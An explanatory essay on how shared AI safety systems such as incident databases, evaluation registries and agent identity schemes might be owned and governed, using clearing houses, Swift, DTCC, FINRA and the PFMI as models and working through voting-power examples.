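# Governing shared AI safety infrastructure: lessons from clearing houses and payment utilities

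## What clearing houses, payment utilities and shared AI safety systems do

Financial market infrastructures (FMIs), such as clearing houses, payment systems and trade repositories, are systems that many firms share to clear, settle or record financial transactions. Banks and brokers that compete for the same customers rely on the same FMIs, and often have only one to choose from. In the United Kingdom, a single depository settles over £1 trillion of securities transactions a day, according to the Bank of England (2026). AI developers and researchers have begun to share systems too, on a far smaller scale. These include databases of harmful incidents, public records of model tests and methods for identifying AI agents. In 2026, advocates also proposed an industry standards body. The financial systems are decades older, so their users and regulators have had time to dispute who should control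 them and to write down the resulting rules.

### One share trade

Suppose an American investor buys ten shares at $50 each. Her broker, Broker A, sends the order to an exchange, which matches it with a sell order from a customer of Broker B. The brokers now have a deal, but in the United States they don't swap the money and shares until one business day later. (Europe plans to move to the same one-day gap in October 2027, according to the 2025 annual report of DTCC, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation.) Either broker could go bust before paying or delivering.

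DTCC, a company that its users own and govern, exists largely to deal with that gap. According to its *Equities Clearing*, it clears and settles nearly all trades between brokers in US shares. DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* describes the steps. The exchange sends the details to DTCC's clearing house. A clearing house, also called a central counterparty, becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so Broker A now owes $500 to the clearing house and Broker B owes it ten shares. The clearing house works out what each firm owes on balance and sends the totals to DTCC's depository, which holds shares as electronic records. The depository moves the shares from Broker B's account to the clearing house's and then to Broker A's, while the brokers' banks move the money.

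If Broker B fails overnight and the share price rises to $54, the clearing house still owes Broker A ten shares. It buys them for $540, collects the agreed $500 from Broker A, and is $40 short. It takes the $40 from margin, the collateral that Broker B had to deposit beforehand. If the margin runs out, the clearing house draws on other funds in a fixed order called the default waterfall. Broker A's customer still gets her shares and may never learn that anything went wrong.

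The clearing house also greatly reduces the cash its members need to settle their trades, by netting what each member buys against what it sells. Suppose that on one day Broker A buys 100 shares from Broker B, Broker B buys 90 from Broker C, and Broker C buys 80 from Broker A, all at $50. Settled one by one, the trades require payments of $5,000, $4,500 and $4,000, or $13,500 in all. With the clearing house in the middle of each trade, Broker A pays $1,000 and receives 20 shares, while Brokers B and C each deliver 10 shares and receive $500.

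DTCC's *Advances in Clearance and Settlement* reports that netting cuts the value of trades that firms must settle by 98% on an average day. It also gives a 28-day sample from late 2018 in which gross balances of $326 billion shrank to $32 billion, a reduction of 90%. The two figures presumably count different things, and DTCC has a reason to lead with the larger one because it is describing its own product. Even at 90%, brokers needed only a tenth of the cash they would otherwise have had to find.

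### One payment abroad

Banks keep accounts with foreign banks so that they can make payments abroad, as the Bank of England's *Cross-border payments* explains. Suppose a bakery in Leeds owes €500 to a flour mill in Ghent. The bakery's bank takes the pounds from the bakery and sends a message to the mill's bank, which takes €500 out of the account that the bakery's bank holds there and credits the mill. No pounds or euros cross the Channel. If the two banks hold no accounts with each other, they use a correspondent bank, a third bank where both have accounts. Less common pairs of currencies need a longer chain of banks, each of which charges fees and runs its own checks for financial crime.

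The message usually travels over Swift, a messaging network based in Belgium. Swift carries payment instructions in a standard format among more than 11,500 institutions, at an average of over 53 million messages a day. The company says in *Who we are* that "we don't actually move money."

Payment systems move money between banks. If the bakery's bank uses a correspondent in Frankfurt that has no account for the mill's bank, the correspondent can pay the mill's bank through T2, the large-value system that links banks across the euro area. Some payment systems settle each payment immediately and in full, which is safe but ties up cash. Others collect payments over the day and settle the net amounts at the end, which needs less cash but leaves the banks exposed to one another until then. CHIPS, a bank-owned dollar system in the United States, handled an average of $2.014 trillion a day in 2025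 (Payments Dive, 2026).

Swift neither holds nor transfers funds, so regulators do not class it as a payment system. The National Bank of Belgium's *The Bank's role in oversight and prudential supervision of financial market infrastructures* (2024) calls it a "critical service provider" because many important payment and settlement systems depend on it for their daily messages. If Swift stopped, account balances would be intact, but thousands of banks would lose their usual way of instructing one another to change them.

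A trade repository is a central electronic database of transactions. It does not guarantee contracts or make payments. Unlike the share trade above, which took place on an exchange in view of the market, many derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) are agreed privately between two firms. For example, the bakery's bank could agree with a dealer to fix an exchange rate for next year without anyone else knowing. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 governments committed to have firms report such contracts to trade repositories. The repository collects the terms of each contract, publishes totals, and gives the authorities firm-by-firm detail.

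### Why rivals share one system

Institutions share a hub partly because it requires far fewer connections. Linking 11,500 institutions directly, with a separate line and message format for each pair, would take about 66 million connections, while a hub needs 11,500. Each new member also makes the hub more useful to existing members, which economists call a network effect.

Netting also favors a single clearing house. Broker A's purchase from Broker B cancels against its sale to Broker C only because the clearing house is the counterparty to both trades. If each trade went through a different clearing house, Broker A would owe cash to one and the other would owe cash to it. Records are also more useful in one place, because a supervisor cannot tell how much a failing bank owes in total from a database that holds half its contracts.

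These forces weaken competition. CPSS-IOSCO described the risks in the final text of its international standards for FMIs, issued in April 2012 with the *Cover note to final report and two consultative documents* (2012). Economies of scale, barriers to entry and legal mandates can give an FMI market power, which it said can result in poorer service, higher prices or too little spending on risk management. It also cautioned that FMIs that compete too hard may lower their risk standards to win business. Breaking up the utility is therefore not a simple solution, and the question of how to govern it remains.

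### The Principles for financial market infrastructures

That 2012 text is the *Principles for financial market infrastructures* (PFMI). The Committee on Payment and Settlement Systems (CPSS), a committee of central banks, wrote it with the technical committee of the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the association of securities regulators. The CPSS was renamed the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) in 2014. The two committees published a draft in March 2011, received 120 comment letters, and replaced three older sets of standards with the final version.

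FMIs had performed well in the 2008 crisis, but the committees still drew lessons from it about managing risk. They used these lessons, and some years of experience with the older standards, to write new standards. The work became more pressing after the crisis because governments pushed far more derivatives trading into clearing houses, which concentrated risk there. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *About the Principles*, the committees also wanted strict risk controls because an FMI that expects a central bank to rescue it may grow careless.

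The PFMI cover five kinds of infrastructure. Three of them, the payment system, the clearing house and the trade repository, appear in the examples above. The fourth, the central securities depository, keeps securities accounts and guards against anyone creating, destroying or altering securities by accident or fraud. The fifth, the securities settlement system, transfers securities from one account to another, usually only if the payment goes through. In many countries one company does both of these last two jobs, as DTCC's depository did in the share trade.

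The 24 principles fall into nine groups. Not all apply to every kind of FMI, and the last column of the table shows which apply to a trade repository.

| Group | Principles | What they ask for | Trade repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| General organisation | 1–3 | A sound legal basis, clear governance, a framework for managing risk | All |
| Credit and liquidity | 4–7 | Enough collateral, margin and cash to withstand a participant's failure | None |
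| Settlement | 8–10 | Final settlement by the end of the due day, in central bank money where practical | None |
| Depositories and exchange of value | 11–12 | Safe custody; neither half of an exchange completes without the other | None |
| Default management | 13–14 | Clear procedures when a participant fails; protection for its customers | None |
| Business and operational risk | 15–17 | Reserves against business losses, safe investments, reliable systems | 15 and 17 |
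| Access | 18–20 | Fair and open entry on published criteria; control of risks from indirect users and linked systems | All |
| Efficiency | 21–22 | Service that meets users' needs; standard communication formats | All |
| Transparency | 23–24 | Public rules and fees; data for authorities and the public | All |

Twenty-two principles apply to a clearing house and twelve to a trade repository. Principle 24, on giving data to authorities and the public, applies only to trade repositories.

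The text also sets out five responsibilities for the authorities. They should regulate and oversee FMIs (A), have the powers and resources to do so (B), publish their policies (C), apply the principles consistently (D) and cooperate with one another (E).

These standards are not law, because the committees cannot legislate, and central banks traditionally enforced them by persuasion. According to the National Bank of Belgium, this "soft law" has become more binding over time. The European Union wrote the standards for clearing houses into a binding regulation in 2012 and those for depositories into another in 2014. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission did the same by rule, at times almost word for word. Under Principle 4, an FMI should hold enough resources to absorb, "with a high degree of confidence", whatever any one participant might fail to pay. The same phrase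 appears in a filing on the federal site govinfo in which US clearing agencies describe how they meet the Commission's rule. Other countries leave the principles in a central bank policy statement or combine the two methods.

The committees check on progress in 28 jurisdictions. For example, in CPMI-IOSCO's *Implementation monitoring of PFMI* (2026), reviewers from other countries compared UK rules with each principle. They found the rules for payment systems consistent with all of the relevant principles, but the rules for depositories had gaps, including a failure to match Principle 10, on physical deliveries. The report came out in April 2026 but covers only the written rules, as they stood in September 2023. A separate kind of review looks at how FMIs behave in practice, but CPMI's *Monitoring the implementation of the PFMI* states that those reviews carry no ratings, so a country can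 get the top rating for its rules without the international reviewers publishing any rating of how its clearing house operates.

### Three shared systems for AI

An incident database collects reports of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm and publishes them in a searchable record. The best-known example is the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, though most of the material is news coverage, and reports of the same event are grouped under one incident number. By September 2026 the numbers had reached 1697. Incident 1695 concerns a medical note-taking tool that reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic mushroom use to an Australian patient's file. Incident 1690, added the same month, concerns a Kansas police lieutenant who used a licence-plate reader system to track his estranged wife, a case local news reported in October 2022. The numbers reflect when editors add incidents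 more than when the incidents happen, so a rising count does not show that AI has become more dangerous.

An evaluation registry records AI models' test scores, along with the model version, the test, the settings and who ran the test, so that readers can compare results. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), which researchers at Stanford University launched in 2022, is an early example. Until then, developers had chosen their own tests, and by the researchers' count the average model had results on fewer than a fifth of HELM's core set. The Stanford team ran 30 models on the same tests under the same conditions and published the prompts, answers and scores. The team ran the tests itself, whereas a registry that accepts results from developers has to trust what they submit.

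A model identity system is a register and set of credentials that show which model or agent is acting and who is responsible for it. It takes proof of who operates an agent and issues a credential that strangers can check. One working example is Web Bot Auth, a method that the internet company Cloudflare has promoted since 2025. The operator publishes a cryptographic key at a known web address. Its agent signs each request to a website with a matching secret key, and the website uses the published key to check the signature. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way. The website can then tell which company runs the agent, but not which version of the model it is using or whom it is acting for.

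### Their nearest financial relatives

An incident database most resembles a trade repository, in that many parties submit records and the public and the authorities use them. The two differ most in how records are submitted. Each party to a derivative has its own copy of the terms, so one party's record can reveal a mistake or omission in the other's. An AI developer that discovers a near miss (an event that could have become an incident but did not) may have the only record of it.

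Evaluation registries also resemble repositories. Both need a common format, since scores from tests with different settings cannot be meaningfully combined. Registries also need some of the safeguards that depositories use to prevent anyone from altering entries later.

Model identity systems combine a register with credentials. The register resembles the Legal Entity Identifier system, which gives companies a 20-character code used in financial reports worldwide. The credentials are more like a connection to Swift, the financial messaging network, because others may come to refuse anyone without one. If most websites turned away unsigned agents, whoever could cancel an agent's signature would have considerable power over its operator, even though the system handled no money.

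None of the three shares the defining function of a clearing house, because no AI body takes on its members' losses. CPSS-IOSCO name operational risk as the primary danger for a repository, meaning that its data could be wrong, leaked or unavailable. The eleven principles that apply to clearing houses but not to repositories are mostly about collateral, settlement and default, and have little to offer AI directly. The principles on governance, access, operations and disclosure are much more applicable. Members of a clearing house have reason to watch it closely because they may have to pay for its mistakes. That useful incentive is lost with an incident database, where a bad entry mostly hurts people who aren't members.

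Clearing houses and shared AI safety systems also differ in the motive to join. A broker that stays out of a clearing house loses the benefit of netting, so clearing is a club good, meaning that those who do not pay can be excluded. Safety knowledge that everyone can read is a public good. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) argues that markets may supply too little of it, because each company bears the cost of its own safety work while everyone benefits, whether or not they contributed. The argument is theoretical, with climate and vaccines as precedents, and the paper does not measure how much AI firms hold back. It suggests why brokers built clearing houses largely for themselves, and why an AI incident database that relies on developers to volunteer their own failures may be slow to fill.

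### Three forms of capture

People have an incentive to control a body that everyone needs and few can leave. Capture means steering a shared body towards one group's interests, and that group can be of several kinds.

Capture by large members occurs when the heaviest users shape the rules to disadvantage smaller rivals. For instance, the big dealers on a clearing house's risk committee might set the capital requirement for new members so high that only big dealers can meet it.

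Owners or managers capture the body when they put their own returns or positions ahead of its users' interests. A clearing house with outside shareholders could risk very little of its own money in a default, leaving members to bear the losses while the shareholders keep the fees. In a user-owned utility such as Swift, heavier users hold more shares, so the owners and the large members are the same firms, and the separate danger is capture by managers.

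A government captures the body when it uses it for the state's own purposes. After the September 2001 attacks, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment records from Swift, and the public learned of it only when newspapers reported it in 2006. Whether that was capture or legitimate law enforcement is open to dispute. The two will often be hard to tell apart, because the PFMI call on public authorities to oversee these systems.

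The remedies conflict with each other. Giving members more seats reduces the managers' control but increases that of the largest firms. A stronger public supervisor can restrain both, but it also gives the government a new means of influence.

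## Who owns the utility and how votes are shared

The owners of a company normally vote on who runs it and keep whatever money is left after it pays its bills. In a user-owned utility, the customers have both rights. These customers range from global banks to small brokers, so they need a way to divide the votes. Swift divides them with a formula based on how much each customer pays.

### Swift's shares and seats

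Under Swift's by-laws, as amended in June 2024 (Swift, 2024), any organisation that meets the eligibility criteria may use the network. To hold shares, it must also be in the same type of business as the existing shareholders and take part in sending financial messages. Only about 2,335 of roughly 11,800 users held shares, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024). A user with little traffic can decline to buy shares, but once its fees entitle it to five or more, it must buy them. This costs at least €52,300 at the price of €10,460 a share that Swift set in June 2026.

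Each Swift shareholder's stake is proportional to the fees it pays for network services, including fees paid by subsidiaries registered under its name. Swift had 108,192 shares in issue at the start of 2024, so a bank that paid 1% of all shareholders' fees should have held about 1,082 shares. At least every three years, the board recalculates the holdings from the previous year's fees. If the bank paid only 0.5% of those fees, it gives up about 541 shares, and Swift pays it their value, calculated from the latest accounts. Users whose traffic has grown buy new shares at the same price.

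Swift's shareholders can't sell their shares to each other or to outsiders, except as part of a merger or similar restructuring. A hedge fund therefore can't buy a stake, and a large bank can gain votes only by using Swift more or by taking over another bank that uses it.

Until October 2026, Swift's shareholders elected a board of up to 25 directors from candidates nominated by country. The shareholders in each country form a National Member Group, and Swift ranked the countries by the number of shares their institutions held. Each of the top six could propose two directors, and each of the next ten could propose one. The remaining countries could together propose up to three more. All shareholders then voted on the nominees at a general meeting. If they rejected a country's first choice, the country nominated someone else, and if they rejected that person too, the seat stayed empty for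 three years. A country that fell in the ranking after a share reallocation could lose its director early.

Swift describes this design as a way to reflect usage while keeping the network neutral, and it did restrain the heaviest users. A country with 30% of the shares got two seats, the same as the country ranked sixth. The top six countries together filled 12 of the 25 seats, one short of a majority. At the general meeting each share carries one vote, but the shareholders of any one country can together cast no more than 20% of the votes. Changing the by-laws takes 75% of the votes cast, so no country can block a change alone.

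These limits all apply to countries, and the by-laws set no separate ceiling for a single bank. They also don't specify how the shareholders in a country should agree on a nominee, so a bank that dominates its national group may face little opposition within it. Holders of 10% of the shares can force a special meeting, which gives large users a power that small ones lack.

A 15-member Supervisory Board has now replaced Swift's 25 directors. It has a chair, four independent members and ten members with ties to shareholders, according to Asset Servicing Times' *Swift creates new Supervisory Board*. Swift's *Position Specification* attributes the change to a Belgian law of April 2025 that required separate boards for management and supervision. A separate Swift Council is to represent shareholders and customers. Big users are still well represented on the Supervisory Board. Of the 15 people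 listed in Swift's *Supervisory Board* (2026), 11 work for commercial banks, including JPMorgan, Citi, HSBC and BNP Paribas.

### DTCC and The Clearing House

DTCC also allocates its common shares in proportion to members' use of its clearing houses and depository. Some members must buy the shares, and others may (DTCC, 2024). A 2014 filing with the SEC, the US securities regulator, provides for a reallocation at least every three years, as at Swift. In 2026, members' representatives held 13 of the 21 board seats, according to the news service Mondo Visione. Two more directors came from the holders of DTCC's preferred shares: ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation.

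DTCC (2026) reported net income of $177.8 million for the first three months of the year, up 29% on the same months of 2025, which fits poorly with the common description of such utilities as running near cost. DTCC's users own it, and a clearing house needs reserves against business losses, so the profit isn't simply money taken from users to benefit outsiders. But a member that may buy shares and chooses not to still pays the fees and has no claim on the surplus.

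The Clearing House, which runs the dollar payment system CHIPS, has a narrower set of owners. A group of large banks owns it, though many smaller banks use its services. Some small banks disliked depending on a network that their biggest competitors controlled, which helped build support for FedNow, the Federal Reserve's rival service. The group of people who govern these utilities can also be small. For example, Mark Monaco of Bank of America sits on Swift's new board and represents his bank on the board of The Clearing House's payments company.

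### Hansmann's theory of ownership

Henry Hansmann, a law professor at Yale, gave an influential account of why customers own some firms and investors own others in *The Ownership of Enterprise* (1996). Many groups deal with a firm: customers, workers, suppliers, and the people who provide its capital. Any of these groups could own it, and the rest would then deal with it by contract. Both positions have costs, and Hansmann argued that the forms of ownership that survive in an industry tend to be those with the lowest total:

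total cost = cost of ownership to the group that owns the firm + cost of contracting to all the other groups

Contracting with a monopoly is expensive for customers. An outside owner can overcharge them because they have nowhere else to go, and some will give up transactions that would have been worthwhile at a fair price. Customers who own the firm have no reason to overcharge themselves.

Ownership also has drawbacks, because owners have to monitor the managers, bear the risk of losses and reach decisions together. Investors can agree fairly easily because nearly all of them want the shares to be worth more, but users may want quite different things. About half of Swift's traffic in 2023 concerned securities and 45% concerned payments, so a bank that mainly looks after securities and a bank that mainly sends payments could easily disagree about which service to upgrade first. Such disputes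 take time, and a majority may settle them by shifting costs onto the minority.

Suppose investors own a payment network. They spend £1 million a year on supervision and meetings, and monopoly prices cost the users £10 million, for a total of £11 million. If the users own it instead, supervision and meetings cost £4 million and borrowing costs £2 million more than before, so the total falls to £6 million. But if the users disagree so much that supervision and meetings cost £12 million, the total rises to £14 million and they would do better to sell the network to investors.

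The theory fits Swift reasonably well, since its members want cheap and reliable messages and each member's votes are roughly proportional to what it pays. It also fits farmers' cooperatives, which tend to work best when members grow much the same crop. The evidence is mostly patterns like these across industries. Tax rules, regulation and inertia also affect which forms of ownership survive, so an arrangement's survival does not prove it was the cheapest.

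### Visa and Mastercard

Visa and Mastercard started as associations of banks and became listed companies, Mastercard in 2006 and Visa in 2008. As associations, they ran the card networks and set a default "interchange" fee for each purchase. If the fee is 2%, the cardholder's bank keeps $2 of a $100 purchase and sends $98 to the shop's bank, which usually passes the cost on to the shop. Unlike the banks, shops had no vote in the associations.

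Antitrust law was a major reason for the change. In 2001 a US federal court ruled against Visa and Mastercard for barring their member banks from issuing American Express and Discover cards, and merchants were suing over fees. When an association of competitors sets a price, a court may treat this as price-fixing. A single company that sets its own prices faces less of that risk. Mastercard's banks kept about 41% of the equity but gave up their general voting rights. Visa's US banks remained responsible for the older lawsuits through a special class of shares, which lose value as Visa sets money aside for settlements.

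Both companies now have outside shareholders and very high margins. Visa earned $19.7 billion of net income on $35.9 billion of revenue in its 2024 financial year. On Hansmann's account, bank ownership should have protected the banks from such margins. But giving votes to one group of users does little for another group with opposing interests. Bank ownership did not protect merchants, because the banks that controlled the association also received the interchange fee. Merchants kept suing after the conversions.

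### The dispute over for-profit clearing houses

Ownership of many clearing houses also passed from their members to outside investors. The parent of CME Clearing, for example, was a member-owned exchange until 2000 and sold shares to the public in 2002. The members gave up ownership but continued to contribute to the guaranty fund, the shared pool that covers losses beyond a defaulting member's own collateral.

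Paolo Saguato, a law professor at George Mason University, objects to this split. In *The Ownership of Clearinghouses*, he argues that shareholders have the control and the profits but little money at stake, while members bear the final losses and have no right to control or monitor the business. In a 2021 post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, he reports that CME Clearing's parent put in $150 million, about 4.1% of the guaranty fund. At ICE Clear Credit, which clears contracts that pay out if a company defaults on its debts, members put in $3.1 billion and the firm $50 million, about 1.6%.

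Saguato proposes giving control to those who bear the losses. His later article, *Financial Regulation, Corporate Governance, and the Hidden Costs of Clearinghouses*, sets out a more gradual route. Clearing houses would put more of their own money at risk, issue securities that convert into another form when capital runs short, and include several kinds of stakeholder on their boards. If a clearing house got into serious trouble, its rescue could include returning ownership to its members, who would already be paying by then.

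Erik Gerding's *Remutualization* (2020) gives this some support, citing evidence that partnerships and customer-owned banks and insurers tend to take less risk than investor-owned ones, or to treat customers better. But those are different businesses. The depositors who own a mutual bank don't compete with one another and have little to gain from keeping new depositors out.

Large derivatives dealers do compete, and Greenberger (2013) argued in *Diversifying Clearinghouse Ownership in Order to Safeguard Free and Open Access* that clearing houses under their control had put profits first. He argued that a broader set of owners would help other firms gain access. If he is right, returning clearing houses to their biggest members could replace shareholder capture with dealer capture.

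A third view leaves ownership mostly unchanged. Cox and Steigerwald, in *"Incomplete demutualization" and financial market infrastructure*, want regulators to concentrate on giving both the operator and the members good reasons to cooperate when a member defaults. They warn that a continuing fight over governance could prevent a clearing house in crisis from recovering. This is a serious problem for any plan that changes the owners during a rescue. Saguato is more convincing about the mismatch between control and losses, which is clear from his figures. The case for returning ownership to members is weaker, because it also needs evidence that member-owned clearing houses manage risk better and let rivals in.

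### Five developers and one database

If AI developers owned an incident database together, they would have to divide the votes. Suppose five developers, A to E, file 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the reports, and votes are allocated according to use, as they are at Swift. A proposal passes if it gets more than half of the votes.

Developer A has 40% of the votes but more than 40% of the power. One way to measure this power is the Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf. In 1965 he used it to show that three of the six districts on a New York county board could never change the result of a vote, even though each had votes. The method is to list every group of members that could pass a proposal, then count one swing vote for each member whose departure would make the group lose.

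| Winning group | Votes (%) | Members with a swing vote |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 70 | A, B |
| A, C | 55 | A, C |
| A, B, C | 85 | A |
| A, B, D | 80 | A, B |
| A, B, E | 75 | A, B |
| A, C, D | 65 | A, C |
| A, C, E | 60 | A, C |
| A, D, E | 55 | A, D, E |
| B, C, D | 55 | B, C, D |
| A, B, C, D | 95 | None |
| A, B, C, E | 90 | A |
| A, B, D, E | 85 | A |
| A, C, D, E | 70 | A |
| B, C, D, E | 60 | B, C, D |
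| All five | 100 | None |

Of the 25 swing votes, A has 11 (44%), B and C each have five (20%), D has three (12%) and E has one (4%). B files twice as many reports as C but has no more power, because either can give A a majority, and without A each needs both the other and D.

The obvious alternatives are to give each member one vote or to cap the largest holdings. The table below includes a cap modelled on Swift's, which limits A and B to 20 votes each and discards their excess votes. That leaves 70 votes in total, so a proposal needs more than 35 to pass.

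| Developer | Share of reports | Power if votes follow use | Power with one vote each | Power with a 20% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 44% | 20% | 31% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 20% | 31% |
| C | 15% | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| D | 10% | 12% | 20% | 8% |
| E | 5% | 4% | 20% | 8% |

(The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

The cap weakens A, but most of the power A loses goes to B, the second-largest developer, and D ends up worse off. Any cap between 20% and 30% gives the same result. If rule changes need 75% of the votes, as at Swift, A and B can each block a change alone, with or without the cap.

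Giving each member one vote treats the small developers far better, but C, D and E could then outvote the two companies that file 70% of the reports and perhaps pay most of the bills. A company could also gain votes by registering its subsidiaries as members. If E registered three, it would have four of the eight votes. Swift avoids this by adding a subsidiary's fees to its parent's.

The Banzhaf index treats all combinations of members as equally likely, but in real companies they rarely are. If A and B nearly always vote together, their combined 70% decides nearly every vote, and the other three have almost no influence.

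Allocating votes by the number of incidents each developer reports gives developers a small incentive to be honest, because those that conceal incidents get fewer votes. But careful developers with few incidents to report also get fewer votes, and a developer that wants more influence can file hundreds of trivial reports. Allocating votes by fees paid would avoid both problems but give the richest companies the most control.

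### Who counts as a user

Several groups besides developers could claim to be users. The developer of the medical note-taking tool that reportedly put a false statement in a patient's record might submit a report about it. A clinic deciding whether to buy the tool would want to read that report, as would an evaluator designing a test for similar errors. The patient may never have heard of the database, but had the most to lose if nobody recorded the error.

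Deployers, evaluators and developers all transact with the database, so in Hansmann's terms they could sensibly own part of it. Deployers, such as clinics, want full, searchable records, evaluators want the technical details, and developers want to learn from one another's failures while revealing as little as possible about their own. People who may be harmed are much harder to include because they are numerous and scattered, and most don't know in advance that they are at risk.

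Limiting membership to developers would repeat the weakness of the card associations. If someone proposed that the database publish the developer's name with every near miss, the rule could embarrass all five developers. They would all vote against it, and it would fail whether votes follow use, go one to each member or are capped. Hansmann's theory treats shared interests among owners as an advantage because they make decisions easier. Here, though, the developers share an interest in leaving details out of the record, and the people who need a full record would have no vote, like the shops that paid interchange fees.

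One solution is to give each group its own block of votes. If developers had 40% and deployers, evaluators and representatives of the public had 20% each, the developers could pass a proposal with the help of any one other group, and the other three together could outvote them. Counting swings as before, with each group voting as one, gives the developers half of the power and the others a sixth each. How well this balances power depends on whether the groups are really separate. Many developers also deploy their own models, evaluators often do paid work for developers, and somebody has to choose the public's representatives.

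The utility could also be a non-profit with no owners. Hansmann explained non-profits partly as a response to services whose quality the customer cannot judge, and few readers of an incident database can tell what is missing from it. A non-profit has no shareholders who gain by leaving incidents out, but it also has no owners with a strong reason to watch its managers. If its main donors are AI developers, they may have as much influence as they would have had as shareholders.

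## Who sits on the board: member directors, public directors and committees

A utility's shareholders may meet only once a year. Between meetings, a board of directors hires the managers, approves the rules and decides how much risk to take. Suppose the five developers in the earlier example each put an employee on the board of their incident database, and the board has to decide whether to publish a report of a near miss involving Developer A's model. A's director knows the most about the case and has the most reason to keep it quiet. The other four also have a reason to keep it quiet, because their own companies' near misses may come up next month. Financial regulators have dealt with such conflicts with rules on how directors behave and seats reserved for people from outside the industry.

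### Principle 2 of the PFMI

Principle 2, on governance, requires an FMI's objectives to give high priority to its own safety and efficiency, and to explicitly support financial stability and other public interests. A written objective changes which arguments a director can use. For example, if an incident database exists to stop harmful failures from recurring, a director who wants to leave out developers' names has to explain how that would help. The director could defend the omission by saying the members want it if the database existed to serve them.

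An FMI must also write down who is responsible for what, and disclose this to its owners, users and regulators, with an outline for the public. An incident database that followed this rule would state whether an editor, the chief executive or the board can withdraw a published record, and who hears an appeal.

The board also needs documented procedures, including for handling directors' conflicts of interest, and has to review its own performance and each director's. A director with a conflict usually declares it, leaves the room and doesn't vote. This works for Developer A's near miss, since four directors remain. But if the board is voting on whether to name developers in all near misses, all five directors have the same conflict, and nobody would be left to decide.

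Partly for this reason, Principle 2 calls for directors with suitable skills and incentives, which typically means including some who aren't executives of the FMI. The guidance encourages independent directors but sets no minimum number, so it allows boards like Swift's, where commercial bankers hold most seats.

The requirements for managing risk are more specific. The board has to set out how much risk the FMI will accept and who decides in an emergency. The staff who control risk need enough authority, independence and resources, and access to the board. A clearing house's risk manager might want to raise margin on a volatile product but report to an executive whose bonus depends on trading volume. If the manager can't go directly to the board, the warning may never reach a director. An evaluation registry would have a similar problem if a technician found that a large member's scores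 could not be reproduced, and the technician's boss was negotiating that member's renewal.

Finally, major decisions should reflect the legitimate interests of direct and indirect users and other stakeholders. The FMI must disclose these decisions to the people affected and, if they affect the wider market, to the public. Much of Principle 2 depends on words like "appropriate" and "legitimate". An outside reviewer can also check that a conflict policy exists far more easily than whether directors follow it.

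### Risk committees and independent directors

EU law is more exact. EMIR, the 2012 regulation on clearing houses, requires at least a third of a clearing house's directors, and no fewer than two, to be independent. These directors can't have a business, family or other relationship that creates a conflict of interest involving the clearing house, its controlling shareholders, its managers or its members, and must have had none for the previous five years. The clearing house can't tie their pay to its business performance.

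EMIR also requires a risk committee made up of clearing members, the members' clients and independent directors. No group may have a majority, and an independent director chairs the committee. It advises the board on matters such as new risk models, default procedures or membership criteria. The board can reject the advice but must promptly tell its supervisor if it does.

This makes it harder for big dealers to set a capital requirement that keeps smaller rivals out. On a committee of four dealers, three clients and two independent directors, the dealers would need one more vote even to recommend it. The clients want more dealers to choose from, so they will probably object. The committee offers less protection when dealers and clients want the same thing. Both have to post margin, for example, so they could combine their seven votes to ask for less of it.

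In 2023 the SEC adopted a rule that a majority of a clearing agency's directors must be independent. If members hold most of the shareholder votes, the minimum falls to 34%. The lower minimum is reasonable if bearing the clearing house's losses already gives members a strong motive to keep it safe. Members of an AI incident database wouldn't bear the losses from its mistakes in the same way, so the case for the exception is weaker there.

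### FINRA's public majority

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a self-regulatory organisation that writes and enforces rules for US brokers under the SEC's supervision. Its rules on board seats stem from a scandal at its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which regulated dealers and also owned Nasdaq, the market where they traded.

Nasdaq dealers could then quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz reported that, for 70 of 100 heavily traded shares, dealers almost never used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them again at unchanged quotes lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth. In 1996 the SEC censured the NASD for failing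 to police its market and criticised the dealers' influence over the association. The NASD agreed to fill at least half of its board with public and other non-industry members.

FINRA's by-laws go further and require public governors (its term for directors) to outnumber industry governors. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, counts 12 public governors and 10 from industry. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with an industry member. FINRA's members elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium-sized and large firms, so the largest firms can't win them all.

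If industry directors vote together, a one-seat public majority can outvote them only when every public director attends and votes the same way. On a board of six public and five industry directors, a proposal needs six votes to pass when everyone votes, so the industry directors need only one public director to join them. If two public directors miss the meeting, the industry directors can win by five votes to four.

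The Banzhaf index, which counts how often each voter can change a result, makes the imbalance clearer. If the five industry directors vote as a bloc and the public directors vote separately, the bloc has 62 of the 74 swing votes, or 84% of the voting power, with 45% of the seats. If the six public directors also voted as a bloc, they would have all the power, but people chosen for their independence are unlikely to always vote together.

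The index treats each public director as equally likely to vote either way. The table shows how often a united industry group would win if each public director instead supported the industry's position on contested questions only 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, independently of the others.

| Public directors | Industry directors | Public votes industry needs | Industry wins (at 5%) | Industry wins (at 10%) | Industry wins (at 20%) |
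|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 26% | 47% | 74% |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 4% | 15% | 42% |
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 6% | 19% | 50% |
| 9 | 5 | 3 | 1% | 5% | 26% |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 12% | 34% | 73% |

A seventh public director helps a great deal because industry then needs two public votes. An eighth makes things slightly worse, since industry still needs only two and can seek them from one more person. Thomas recommends a margin of two or three seats, and on this small board two would be better than three. FINRA's margin is also two, but industry can seek its two votes from 12 public governors.

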